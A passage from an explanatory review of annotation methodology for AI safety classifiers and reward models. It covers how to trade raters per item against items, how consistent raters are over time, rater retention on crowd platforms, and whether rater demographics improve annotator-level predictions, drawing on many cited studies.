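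*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators judging every translation. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often a repeat study would confirm all the significant differences found in the first. Studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

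Simple algebra explains much of this. If a system's score is the average of all its ratings, and the ratings of an item are independent of one another, the variance of that score is

(K × V₁ + V₂) / (N × K),

where V₁ is the variance between items and V₂ the variance between raters judging the same item. With the total N × K fixed, raising K can only increase the result. Riley and colleagues warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks. Their raters were experts, they had at most three ratings per item, and they only tried to rank systems, without measuring how good any one of them was.

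### When the goal is to measure disagreement

The algebra stops working when a metric first summarizes the raters' answers to an item and then compares the summary with a model's prediction. Suppose that on every item in a test set, 20% of people would say "unsafe". One model correctly predicts 20%, and another ignores the minority and predicts 0%. The developer scores both by absolute error, the distance between the predicted share and the share in the panel. The expected errors are:

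| Raters per item | Model that predicts 20% | Model that predicts 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.200 |

With one rater per item, the model that ignores the minority outperforms the correct model by a wide margin, and with three it still does so narrowly. Adding items without adding raters per item would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The correct model needs about five raters per item to clearly outperform the other.

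Squared error does not have this problem. Its expected value is (prediction − true share)² plus a term for the panel's randomness that is the same for both models. With one rater per item, the correct model scores 0.16 and the other 0.20. A developer who only wants to rank models can therefore sometimes avoid paying for large panels by choosing a better metric. But with any metric, a single rater can't show whether people disagree about a particular item.

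In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study metrics like absolute error. They fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets of human ratings and used them to generate artificial human responses. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human responses and model B's from a slightly distorted one, so a good test should rate A higher. The researchers then counted how many items and responses were needed to detect A's advantage at the usual significance level (p < 0.05).

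Five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a test using mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels. For a fixed number of labels, using fewer items with more raters per item usually made results with this metric more reliable.

The reverse was true of a metric that counts the items on which A's error is smaller than B's. Homan and colleagues give the example of an item where A's error is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If a new panel moves A's error to 0.11, it is still smaller than B's, so the count stays the same but the mean absolute error changes. Larger panels therefore do more to steady the mean than the count, which benefits more from extra items.

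*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) extended the simulation to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", with totals from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 responses per item. The table gives the smallest total at which the test detected the difference between A and B, and the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at that total. Accuracy compares majority votes. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the humans' shares for every category.

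| Data | Accuracy: labels (raters per item) | Total variation: labels (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

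On every dataset, 1,000 labels were enough for at least one metric, and the best design at the smallest total number of labels nearly always had more than ten raters per item. For accuracy, though, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five rows, much as Dorner and Hardt's theorem predicts.

Large panels can hide a difference in accuracy. Each simulated model also gives K answers per item and takes a majority vote. As K grows, the distorted model's vote settles on its most likely answer, which often matches everyone else's. In one set of runs with 2,500 labels on the toxicity distribution, A beat B on accuracy 86% of the time with one response per item and 41% of the time with 100. On total variation, A beat B 86% and 82% of the time.

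Based on these findings, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) suggests using more items if a developer cares about the majority vote and more raters, often more than ten per item, if the developer cares about the range of opinion.

The advice to use more raters is sound, but the specific numbers shouldn't be applied everywhere. With 140 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only seven items, and with 240 raters, 250 labels cover one. Test sets this small can work in the simulation because it distorts model B's answers in the same general way on every item. A real safety classifier may do well on insults and badly on medical advice, and a seven-item test could easily fail to show that. The best number of raters also depends on how designs are judged. When *Forest vs Tree* judged them by the width of the confidence interval for total variation, one to eight raters per item gave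 the best results on these datasets.

### What changes when the same people judge many items

Both simulations treat every response as coming from a new person. In practice, most raters judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them, and annotator-level modeling depends on both. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters.

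They used bootstrapping, which means building many artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from a real one and allowing the same entry to appear more than once. They compared three ways of drawing:

- **Items and raters separately.** The program draws a set of items and a set of raters, then uses every chosen rater's label for every chosen item. A harsh rater is harsh throughout the artificial dataset. This requires data in which everyone judged everything, such as the version of DICES with 350 conversations and 123 raters.
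- **Raters within each item.** The program draws the items, then makes a fresh draw of raters for each one from the people who judged it. This breaks the link between a person's labels on different items, as the earlier simulations did.
- **Whole batches.** The program draws batches of items that the same people judged, then items within each batch, then raters for the batch as a whole. This suits the toxicity data, where the same five people rated each block of 20 comments.

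For each artificial dataset, the researchers again created a model A that matched the human responses and a model B with some responses changed at random. In the main comparison they changed 30%.

On the toxicity data, detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 labels with fresh raters for each item and 2,500 with whole batches. One rater per item was best in both cases. For mean absolute error, it took 500 labels with fresh raters, at a best panel size of 9 raters per item, and 1,000 labels with whole batches, at a best size of 20.

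Labels from the same person are not independent pieces of evidence. If each comment gets one rater and each rater judges a whole batch of 20, then 500 labels sample the habits of only 25 people. Drawing a new rater for every comment could sample up to 500 people. An analysis that treats the two datasets as equivalent overstates the degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information) in the batched data and produces a p-value that is too low.

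The same problem limits how much we can learn about a population by collecting more labels from each rater. If any two labels from one person have a correlation of, say, 0.1 because of that person's habits, 20 labels from each of 25 raters provide only as much information as 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 172, independent labels.

The fivefold increase is approximate. The researchers tested only a few totals, stepping from 250 to 500 to 1,000 to 2,500, so the real increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. A panel of 20 on the toxicity data also has to reuse the same five people several times. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, since it follows from the statistics and also appeared on DICES. There, 5,000 labels were enough for accuracy with either method, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the program kept track of raters.

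The total number of labels needed also rises quickly as the models become more alike. With 20% of B's responses changed, comparing the models by accuracy on the toxicity data required 5,000 labels with whole batches. On DICES, with raters tracked across items, even 50,000 labels were not enough. Developers often compare versions of the same classifier that differ by less than 20%, so a total of 1,000 labels is better read as a minimum than a target.

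Assigning raters carefully can recover some of the loss. Riley and colleagues found that the English–German rankings were roughly twice as stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a given document as when assignment was unrestricted. A strict rater then marks down all the systems, so the strictness largely cancels out when the developer compares them.

### Training data follows different rules

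These evaluation results don't show how many raters a training item needs. A test has to measure its own items accurately, but a model in training can combine evidence from thousands of similar items, so an error on one matters less.

When the goal is to predict the merged label, the evidence again favors more items. Khetan and Lipton (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer repeatedly, provided the raters are good enough. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared the two approaches in *Clean or Annotate* with a budget of 12,000 labels. Across four language tasks and three models, 12,000 items labeled once always beat 4,000 items labeled by a majority vote of three. For detecting offensive language, the average scores were 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes.

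Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed approach. They labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that looked most likely to be mislabeled. This scored 81.6 on offensive language, about the same as single labels. But the method is risky for minority views. Its best version picks out items whose labels the model gives a low probability, and a sincere minority judgment can get as low a probability as a careless one. The majority vote that follows would then remove the minority judgment.

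The results change when a model has to predict how opinion divides. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took two training sets, of 549,000 and 392,000 items labeled once, and replaced 5,000 items in each with 500 items labeled ten times, which kept the total number of labels the same. They measured the distance between predicted and human label distributions with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.211 on one test set and from 0.799 to 0.180 on another.

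That is a large improvement from moving about 1% of the labels, but the extra raters may not explain all of it. The items with ten labels came from the same collection as the test items, and the model trained on them last, so it may have learned about that collection as well as about disagreement. On the second test set, accuracy against the older five-rater labels fell from 67.0% to 64.6%, while accuracy against the majority of 100 raters rose from 60.4% to 69.1%.

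*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect of panel size more directly, using that collection, ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 items with 100 judgments each. Kohli trained every model on the same 2,179 items and varied only how many of the 100 judgments went into each item's training label. As in Bielik Guard, the labels were percentages rather than majority votes.

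Kohli scored the models on KL divergence, which measures how closely the predicted percentages match the human ones, and entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is most uncertain on the items that divide people most. The table shows how much of the total improvement from majority labels to full 100-rater percentages each panel size achieved.

| Raters per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
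|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few raters are usually enough to estimate the size of the majority, which has the most influence on KL divergence. Recognizing a divisive item also depends on the shares of the less common answers, which take more raters to estimate. Kohli found the same pattern on a larger version of DICES, where three raters achieved 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

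Kohli's other experiment suggests that KL divergence makes small panels look better than they are. Label smoothing makes every training label slightly less certain by the same amount, whether or not people disagree about the item, and needs no extra raters. In the main comparison, KL divergence was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with full percentages, so smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement. But it did not usefully improve entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every setting, compared with 0.64 for full percentages. Entropy correlation is the more important measure for a developer who wants a classifier to flag contested items for human review.

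These percentages don't show how to divide a fixed budget between raters and items, because Kohli never compared adding raters with adding items at the same total number of labels. Going from 3 raters to 20 on 2,179 items raises the total from 6,537 labels to 43,580, and spending the extra money on new items might have helped more. Kohli also used all 100 judgments on each validation item to decide when to stop training, so a project with only three raters throughout would probably do somewhat worse.

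*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) also finds that the first few raters contribute most. It predicts one rater's label for an emotion from the other raters' labels. On a dataset of acted conversations, seeing one other label multiplied the typical probability given to the correct answer by about 1.8, and seeing a second multiplied it by a further 1.25. On a dataset of conversations with a task-oriented system, the factors were only 1.2 and 1.07. Each item had three raters, so the experiment can't show how much a larger panel would add.

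How a developer feeds the labels to the model may also matter. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that training on percentages instead of single merged labels cut KL divergence by 32% on average across three datasets, with equal or better accuracy. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that, with only a few labels per item, presenting the labels to the model individually did better than averaging them in all 12 comparisons, though no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

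Annotator-level modeling keeps each rater's labels separate. None of these training studies varied the number of raters per item and then checked how well a rater-aware model predicted each person, so the number needed for that is still unknown. It may be small, because such a model can predict how a rater would judge an item they haven't labeled from their labels on similar items. The jury learning data had only five raters per comment.

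Testing such a model is more demanding, and the number of raters needed per item depends on what the developer claims the model can predict. A developer can check predictions of individual labels with one label per item, as long as the model has not seen those labels. Checking the predicted split of opinion on a particular item requires a panel of raters for that item. Gordon and colleagues tested predicted averages on comments with ten ratings each, but if 20% of people hold a minority view, an estimate of that share from ten raters still has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

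Checking how opinions split within a group takes an even larger panel. If the group makes up 10% of the raters, a random panel of 50 contains about five of its members. There is a 33% chance that none of the five holds a view shared by a fifth of the group, so the developer would have to deliberately recruit more members of the group or pay for a panel several times as large.

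## Why must the same raters stay, and what does keeping them take?

A rater who calls a response unsafe when the rest of the panel calls it safe may object to something the others accept, or may have misread the response. The developer can't tell which from one label, and so needs more labels from the same person, linked by a persistent rater ID.

A rater who shares the majority's view but makes mistakes on a quarter of items has only about a 1% chance of dissenting on ten or more of 20 similar items, so ten dissents from one rater probably reflect a real difference of judgment. If ten different raters had each dissented once, the developer could not tell those dissents from ordinary mistakes.

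To measure how noisy a person's labels are, the developer has to show that person items they have already judged, because the noise can't be measured from a pattern across different items.

### What repeat items measure

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran this test on four language tasks. For each task they picked 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. People recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, then labeled the items twice, two weeks apart. On average, a rater repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different raters agreed 66.7% of the time.

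Those two numbers allow a rough split between noise and viewpoint. If everyone had the same tendencies on every item, asking a second person would be no different from asking the first person again, and the two rates would be equal. Any extra disagreement between people comes from lasting differences, so

lasting share = (disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself) / disagreement between raters.

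Applied to the published averages, the formula gives:

| Task | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 23% |

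About three-quarters of the disagreement would have appeared even if one person had labeled the items twice. This estimate is rough because it rests on 16 raters and deliberately difficult items. The noise came from all the raters, not just a few careless ones. The least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their labels, and the most consistent repeated 81.5%.

Noise also limits how well any model can predict a rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favored the same response 68% of the time. If the two choices are independent and raters always pick a side, even a perfect model of these people would predict only 68% to 80% of their choices. The lower figure applies if some pairs are obvious to the rater and the rest are coin flips, and the higher figure applies if every choice is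 equally uncertain. People repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their model.

A few repeated items per rater are enough to estimate how consistent raters are across a whole project, but not how consistent each rater is. If 100 raters each repeat 20 items and typically give the same answer 74% of the time, the standard error of the overall consistency rate is about one percentage point. For a single rater it is about ten points, which is too large to distinguish the most consistent of Abercrombie and colleagues' raters from the least consistent.

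The time between repeats matters too, because people may remember their answer after a few minutes and may have changed their mind after a year. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which self-agreement fell as the gap grew. A developer could repeat some items after two weeks and others after six months, and treat the extra mismatches in the second set as drift.

Repeat items are less useful for explaining why people disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that disagreement between raters indicates differing perspectives if each rater answers repeat items consistently, and an ambiguous item or poor work if they don't. To check this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their final classifications did not explain the agreement rates.

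Few projects have the same rater label an item more than once. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported self-agreement. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), very few practitioners reported measuring it, though one called it "low-hanging fruit".

### Do raters' differences last?

The evidence from safety labeling is mixed. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google had 96 raters answer 25 questions about chatbot conversations, 24 of them about safety. Four months later they repeated the exercise with a second group of 96, which included 19 people from the first. Eleven of those 19 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

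These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each rater gave. Ten contradictions among thousands of answers would be excellent consistency. But 3,199 is a lot even if that person answered all 25 questions about all 990 conversations in both phases, because it would still be 13% of the answers. The actual rate was probably higher, since the average rater judged fewer than half of the conversations.

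In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. One person in PRISM rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, they found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

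Removing inconsistent raters can change the verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's harm judgment flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters had given harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the filter mostly removed lenient people. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use them to screen for it when recruiting.

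Some differences between raters are too regular to be careless mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide.

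The lowest correlation was for whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not pass itself off as therapy.

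Jafari and colleagues traced the disagreements to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the explanations may make the decisions seem more orderly than they were. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study could not measure self-consistency. But random slips would not put C below A in 163 of 170 cases. A persistent ID for each rater makes this pattern visible, and even a simple correction like Raj's, which adjusts for each rater's harshness, would capture much of it.

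*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify raters from their annotations. Four people had labeled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. The researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding, subtracted the part that reflected the sentences being labeled, and trained the classifier to name the rater. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

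They also shuffled the raters' names 5,000 times among the four explanations for each item. Writing style differed much more between raters with the real names than with the shuffled ones, so the items alone didn't account for the differences.

That is good evidence of stable habits, but many of them may be writing habits. Features such as explanation length and use of quotation alone identified the rater 50.2% of the time. The test also measures consistency across items, not over months. Chen and colleagues taught a language model to imitate a rater on this dataset mainly by contrasting explanations that reached the same label, which teaches it more about how the person argues than which verdict they give.

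### When raters leave, join or get new rules

If a rater leaves, the developer can keep using that person's embedding, but the model's predictions will reflect only the labels the person gave before leaving. Nobody can check those predictions against the person's judgments of new kinds of content or ask the person to label old items again.

When participants leave, the group's opinion can also appear to change. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four waves of interviews about AI in museums with the same group, which shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers in the group left, including one of the strongest critics of AI. The paper warns that resistance may appear to have softened partly because those two were gone.

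A newcomer has no labeling history, so the model must treat them as an average rater or an average member of their groups until they have labeled enough comparisons, perhaps a few dozen. Newcomers would be easier to compare with the rest of the pool if they all started on items that existing raters had already judged.

People who stay can also change how they label. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people mark techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The second time, people kept only about 65% of their original technique labels, though the total number of labels barely changed (1,821 before and 1,816 after). They marked the technique called "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often, which suggests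 that they had changed how they told the techniques apart.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes partly as learning. Language models given the second set of labels as examples or training data predicted the labels on the other texts slightly better. But the researchers held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 texts. The second set and the test labels both came after that session, which alone may explain why they match better.

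Experience with a task doesn't guarantee stable labels either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, and did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The expert had designed the labels, yet agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

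Changes in the labeling rules can also make raters look different when they aren't. Suppose a developer's policy first treats all drug-dosage advice as unsafe and later allows it. Raters who left before the change would look stricter than those who joined afterwards, even if they held the same views, and the model would learn the difference as a personal trait.

None of these studies changed the rules partway through, but when a developer does, raters who stay can help measure the effect. They can relabel some old items under the new rules, including items the change doesn't affect, which show how often people change their labels anyway. If they change 25% of their labels on the unaffected items and 40% on the others, the new rules probably account for about 15 percentage points. This comparison requires raters from before the change, and the developer also has to store the version of the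 rules with every label.

### How many raters come back?

Return rates vary widely. Of the 30 people who began the first of Abercrombie and colleagues' four tasks, only 16 finished both rounds of all four, with two weeks between rounds. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental attitudes, 46% to 55% of each group returned for a second wave. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) had a higher rate, with 114 of 149 people on Prolific (76.5%) returning after a year. But all 149 had already completed a five-week study, so the least reliable participants had probably dropped out.

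An older Prolific study found nearly the same retention rate without that advantage. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, 331 people answered a survey in 2018 and 254 of them (76.7%) answered again a year later. Of the 77 who did not, 69 were no longer active on the platform. Better reminders or bonuses might have brought back the other eight, but would probably not have reached those 69.

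The best evidence on what keeps people in a study comes from *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment that randomly varied the pay and the time between five sessions for 1,798 people on Prolific. 80% of people completed all five sessions when they were a week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart.

These figures don't show that weekly sessions keep people for longer, although Prolific's guide recommends short gaps based on them. Five weekly sessions span four weeks, while five sessions at four-week intervals span sixteen. Assuming a constant rate of loss, the weekly group lost about 5.4% of its members per week and the other group about 4.2%. Frequent sessions do collect more labels before people leave, but a developer who needs the same raters a year from now has less reason to schedule sessions close together.

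Pay made no significant difference in that experiment, which compared £6 an hour, £9 an hour, and £9 plus a bonus for finishing. Prolific's guide *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies* (Jones, 2026) reports that raising effective pay by 80% improved retention by less than three percentage points. But *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023), which randomly assigned 225 people on Prolific to different conditions, found that fewer dropped out when paid twice the US minimum wage. Small raises may therefore do little to improve retention, even if large ones help.

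Bonuses for returning can be cheap. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* describes a 2020 study that paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd platform, $12 an hour plus $1 for each follow-up session. Of the 103 people invited back, 86% returned on day 28. At $1 a session, bonuses for a year of weekly sessions would add at most $52 per rater. The study can't show that the bonus caused the high return rate, because everyone was offered it.

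Getting enough of each rater's time may be harder than getting raters to return. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey in which workers on Mechanical Turk said they would commit to about 19 daily sessions of 15 minutes on average, and workers on Toloka, a similar platform, to about 17. Nineteen sessions total 4.75 hours, enough for 285 labels at one label a minute. Markiewicz and colleagues' raters spent about six minutes on each text, and at that rate a worker would produce fewer than 50 labels.

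These figures all come from crowd platforms and may not apply to raters whom a contractor employs for regular shifts. None of the experiments tested guaranteed hours, which could matter more to such workers than a bonus. The Google study suggests that turnover depends heavily on where raters come from. Of the 25 raters from one of its two pools, 14 also took part four months later, compared with 5 of the 71 from the other. But the researchers describe the second group as a different pool, so they may not have tried to bring everyone back.

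### The risks of a permanent pool

Besides the privacy risk of a long-lived ID, keeping the same people for years creates other problems, such as fatigue. Markiewicz and colleagues' raters became more confident and cut their average time per text from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, but their average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6. They reported more effort and frustration after only about a month.

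Raters may also grow more alike. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored a set of texts that included many on which raters had disagreed. Some convergence is to be expected when researchers select texts for large disagreements, because part of each disagreement is chance. But the two raters' new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores. If raters converge like this in a safety project, the dissent that annotator-level modeling is meant to preserve can disappear while the agreement statistics improve.

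The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. In *Whale You Go Green?*, people who returned were older (40.9 years on average, versus 37.2) and scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Conscientious people may rate carefully, but many of a chatbot's users would have quit. Jones advises recruiting experienced participants because they return more often, but acknowledges that they are less naive about studies. They may have learned what researchers usually look for.

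Stored facts about raters also go out of date. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 47.4% of participants reported a mental-health condition at the start and 67.5% did a year later. Anyone using the original answers to choose a jury a year later would have put many participants in the wrong group.

A developer can limit these risks by replacing part of the pool at regular intervals and having newcomers and long-serving raters judge some of the same items. If the two groups' average ratings diverge, the long-serving raters are probably becoming less representative of the population they were recruited to represent. One-off raters are enough for this check because it needs only averages, but the repeat items and modeling individuals still require long-serving raters.

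## Do rater demographics improve the predictions?

A model has no labels from a new rater, so developers often fall back on what the person discloses in a survey, such as age, gender, race and education. These answers improve predictions of an individual's labels only slightly. They are more useful for recruiting a balanced pool and for checking whose judgments a model gets wrong. Each use needs different data:

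- To recruit a balanced pool, a developer needs answers from every applicant before labeling starts, including people who never label anything. Nobody has to link those answers to labels.
- To check a model, a developer needs answers linked to the test labels, and enough raters in each group to measure its error. Gordon and colleagues did this when they compared their models' errors for Black and White raters. The training data can do without demographics.
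- To predict labels, a developer needs answers linked to the training labels, and must also give the model a profile every time it makes a prediction.

### Known raters and new raters

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested the third use on five tasks in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Their data contains 147,297 labels that 2,614 raters, all in the United States, gave to 21,632 texts.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels per rater (about) |
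|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the label each rater gave. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times and scored it with F1 averaged over the possible answers, so that rare answers counted as much as common ones.

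In the first test, the texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data. Attributes improved the predictions a little on all five tasks, and rater IDs improved them much more. Adding attributes to the IDs made no substantial difference, so the model could learn from the raters' labels whatever their attributes would have added.

The second test used new raters. For example, the offensiveness model trained on labels from 183 people and predicted the labels of 53 others. An ID can't help here because the new raters' IDs weren't in the training data. Attributes could have helped, but they added almost nothing on any task. If the model had learned how, say, older women judge offensiveness, some of the gain from the first test should have carried over to older women who weren't in the training data.

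### How a rare profile works as an ID

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the attributes to recognize individuals, so they went back to the first test and compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters who had the most common combinations. Predictions improved most for raters with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for those with common ones.

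In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree. A model that receives this description can learn only what those 17 people have in common. Only one rater was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Every training label with that description came from him, so the model could learn how strict he was and use that to predict his ratings of new comments. If another Black man of the same age and education joined the pool, the model would predict his ratings from the first man's habits.

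Such profiles are common even with four questions. The ten most frequent combinations in the offensiveness data cover only 78 of the 262 raters.

Orlikowski and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that influence their judgments more strongly. The second test doesn't rule this out, since a model can learn little about a rare group from one or two members. But a developer couldn't use such an effect without recruiting many more people with rare profiles.

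### Studies that found larger gains

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They used the toxicity dataset from Kumar and colleagues and described each rater to the model in a sentence or two. Some descriptions covered demographics, and others covered survey answers about the rater's online experience, such as which kinds of sites they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The errors are on the 0–4 toxicity scale.

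| Information about the rater | Average error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

In Fleisig and colleagues' study, demographics improved the predictions and IDs made them worse. But the dataset had no IDs, so they gave a number to each distinct set of answers. More than 91% of those sets each belonged to only one person. The full set of answers was already close to an ID, so the number added only a code that the model handled badly. Jury learning, which gives each rater an embedding, predicted ratings in the same dataset much better with IDs than without them.

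Fleisig and colleagues also split the data by comment, so nearly all the test raters must have appeared in the training data. The drop from 0.88 to 0.69 could come from patterns that groups share, from recognizing individual raters, or from both.

Their more useful result may be that a developer can ask raters fewer questions. A model with only race, social media use and the rater's opinion on toxic posts had an error of 0.79, the same as with all the demographic answers. The opinion alone gave 0.87 and race alone 0.88. Gender alone gave 1.0, which is worse than using no information about the rater. An extra answer shouldn't hurt a well-trained model that much, so small differences between these models may be noise from training.

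Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, argue that models need information about who the raters are as well as what they label. Their model, DiADEM, represents each demographic attribute separately and learns how much weight to give it. It then combines the rater's vector with the text's vector, partly by multiplying them element by element, so an attribute can matter for one text and not for another. Training also penalizes DiADEM for mispredicting how much people disagree about an item.

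On DICES, DiADEM's predictions of disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement. Race and age had the most influence, both there and on VOICED, a dataset about political offense. Shetty and colleagues also report 73.4% accuracy on individual DICES labels, but a model that always guessed "safe" would be right just over 60% of the time on the main version of DICES.

The correlation shows that DiADEM is good at finding divisive conversations, which a model can partly do from the text alone. The weights are also hard to interpret. DICES sorts its US raters into five racial groups, three age groups and two genders, so race and age would rank above gender even if DiADEM mainly used these categories to tell individuals apart. Testing DiADEM on new raters against a text-only model would show how much it has learned about groups.

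### What explains the conflict?

The way researchers split the data probably explains most of it. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested models on two datasets that they had split differently. All the test raters were new in the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) corpus, while only the comments were new in POPQUORN, the source of Orlikowski and colleagues' offensiveness data.

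Cai and Zafarani measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "hateful" label above a randomly chosen "not hateful" one (guessing gives 50%). Adding demographics to five kinds of trained model changed AUC by −0.1 to +0.6 points on MHS and by −0.2 to +7.5 points on POPQUORN. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains on POPQUORN to its small number of comments and high disagreement. Both may contribute, but the models could also have used rare demographic profiles to identify individual raters. On the same POPQUORN comments, Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no gain for raters who weren't in the training data.

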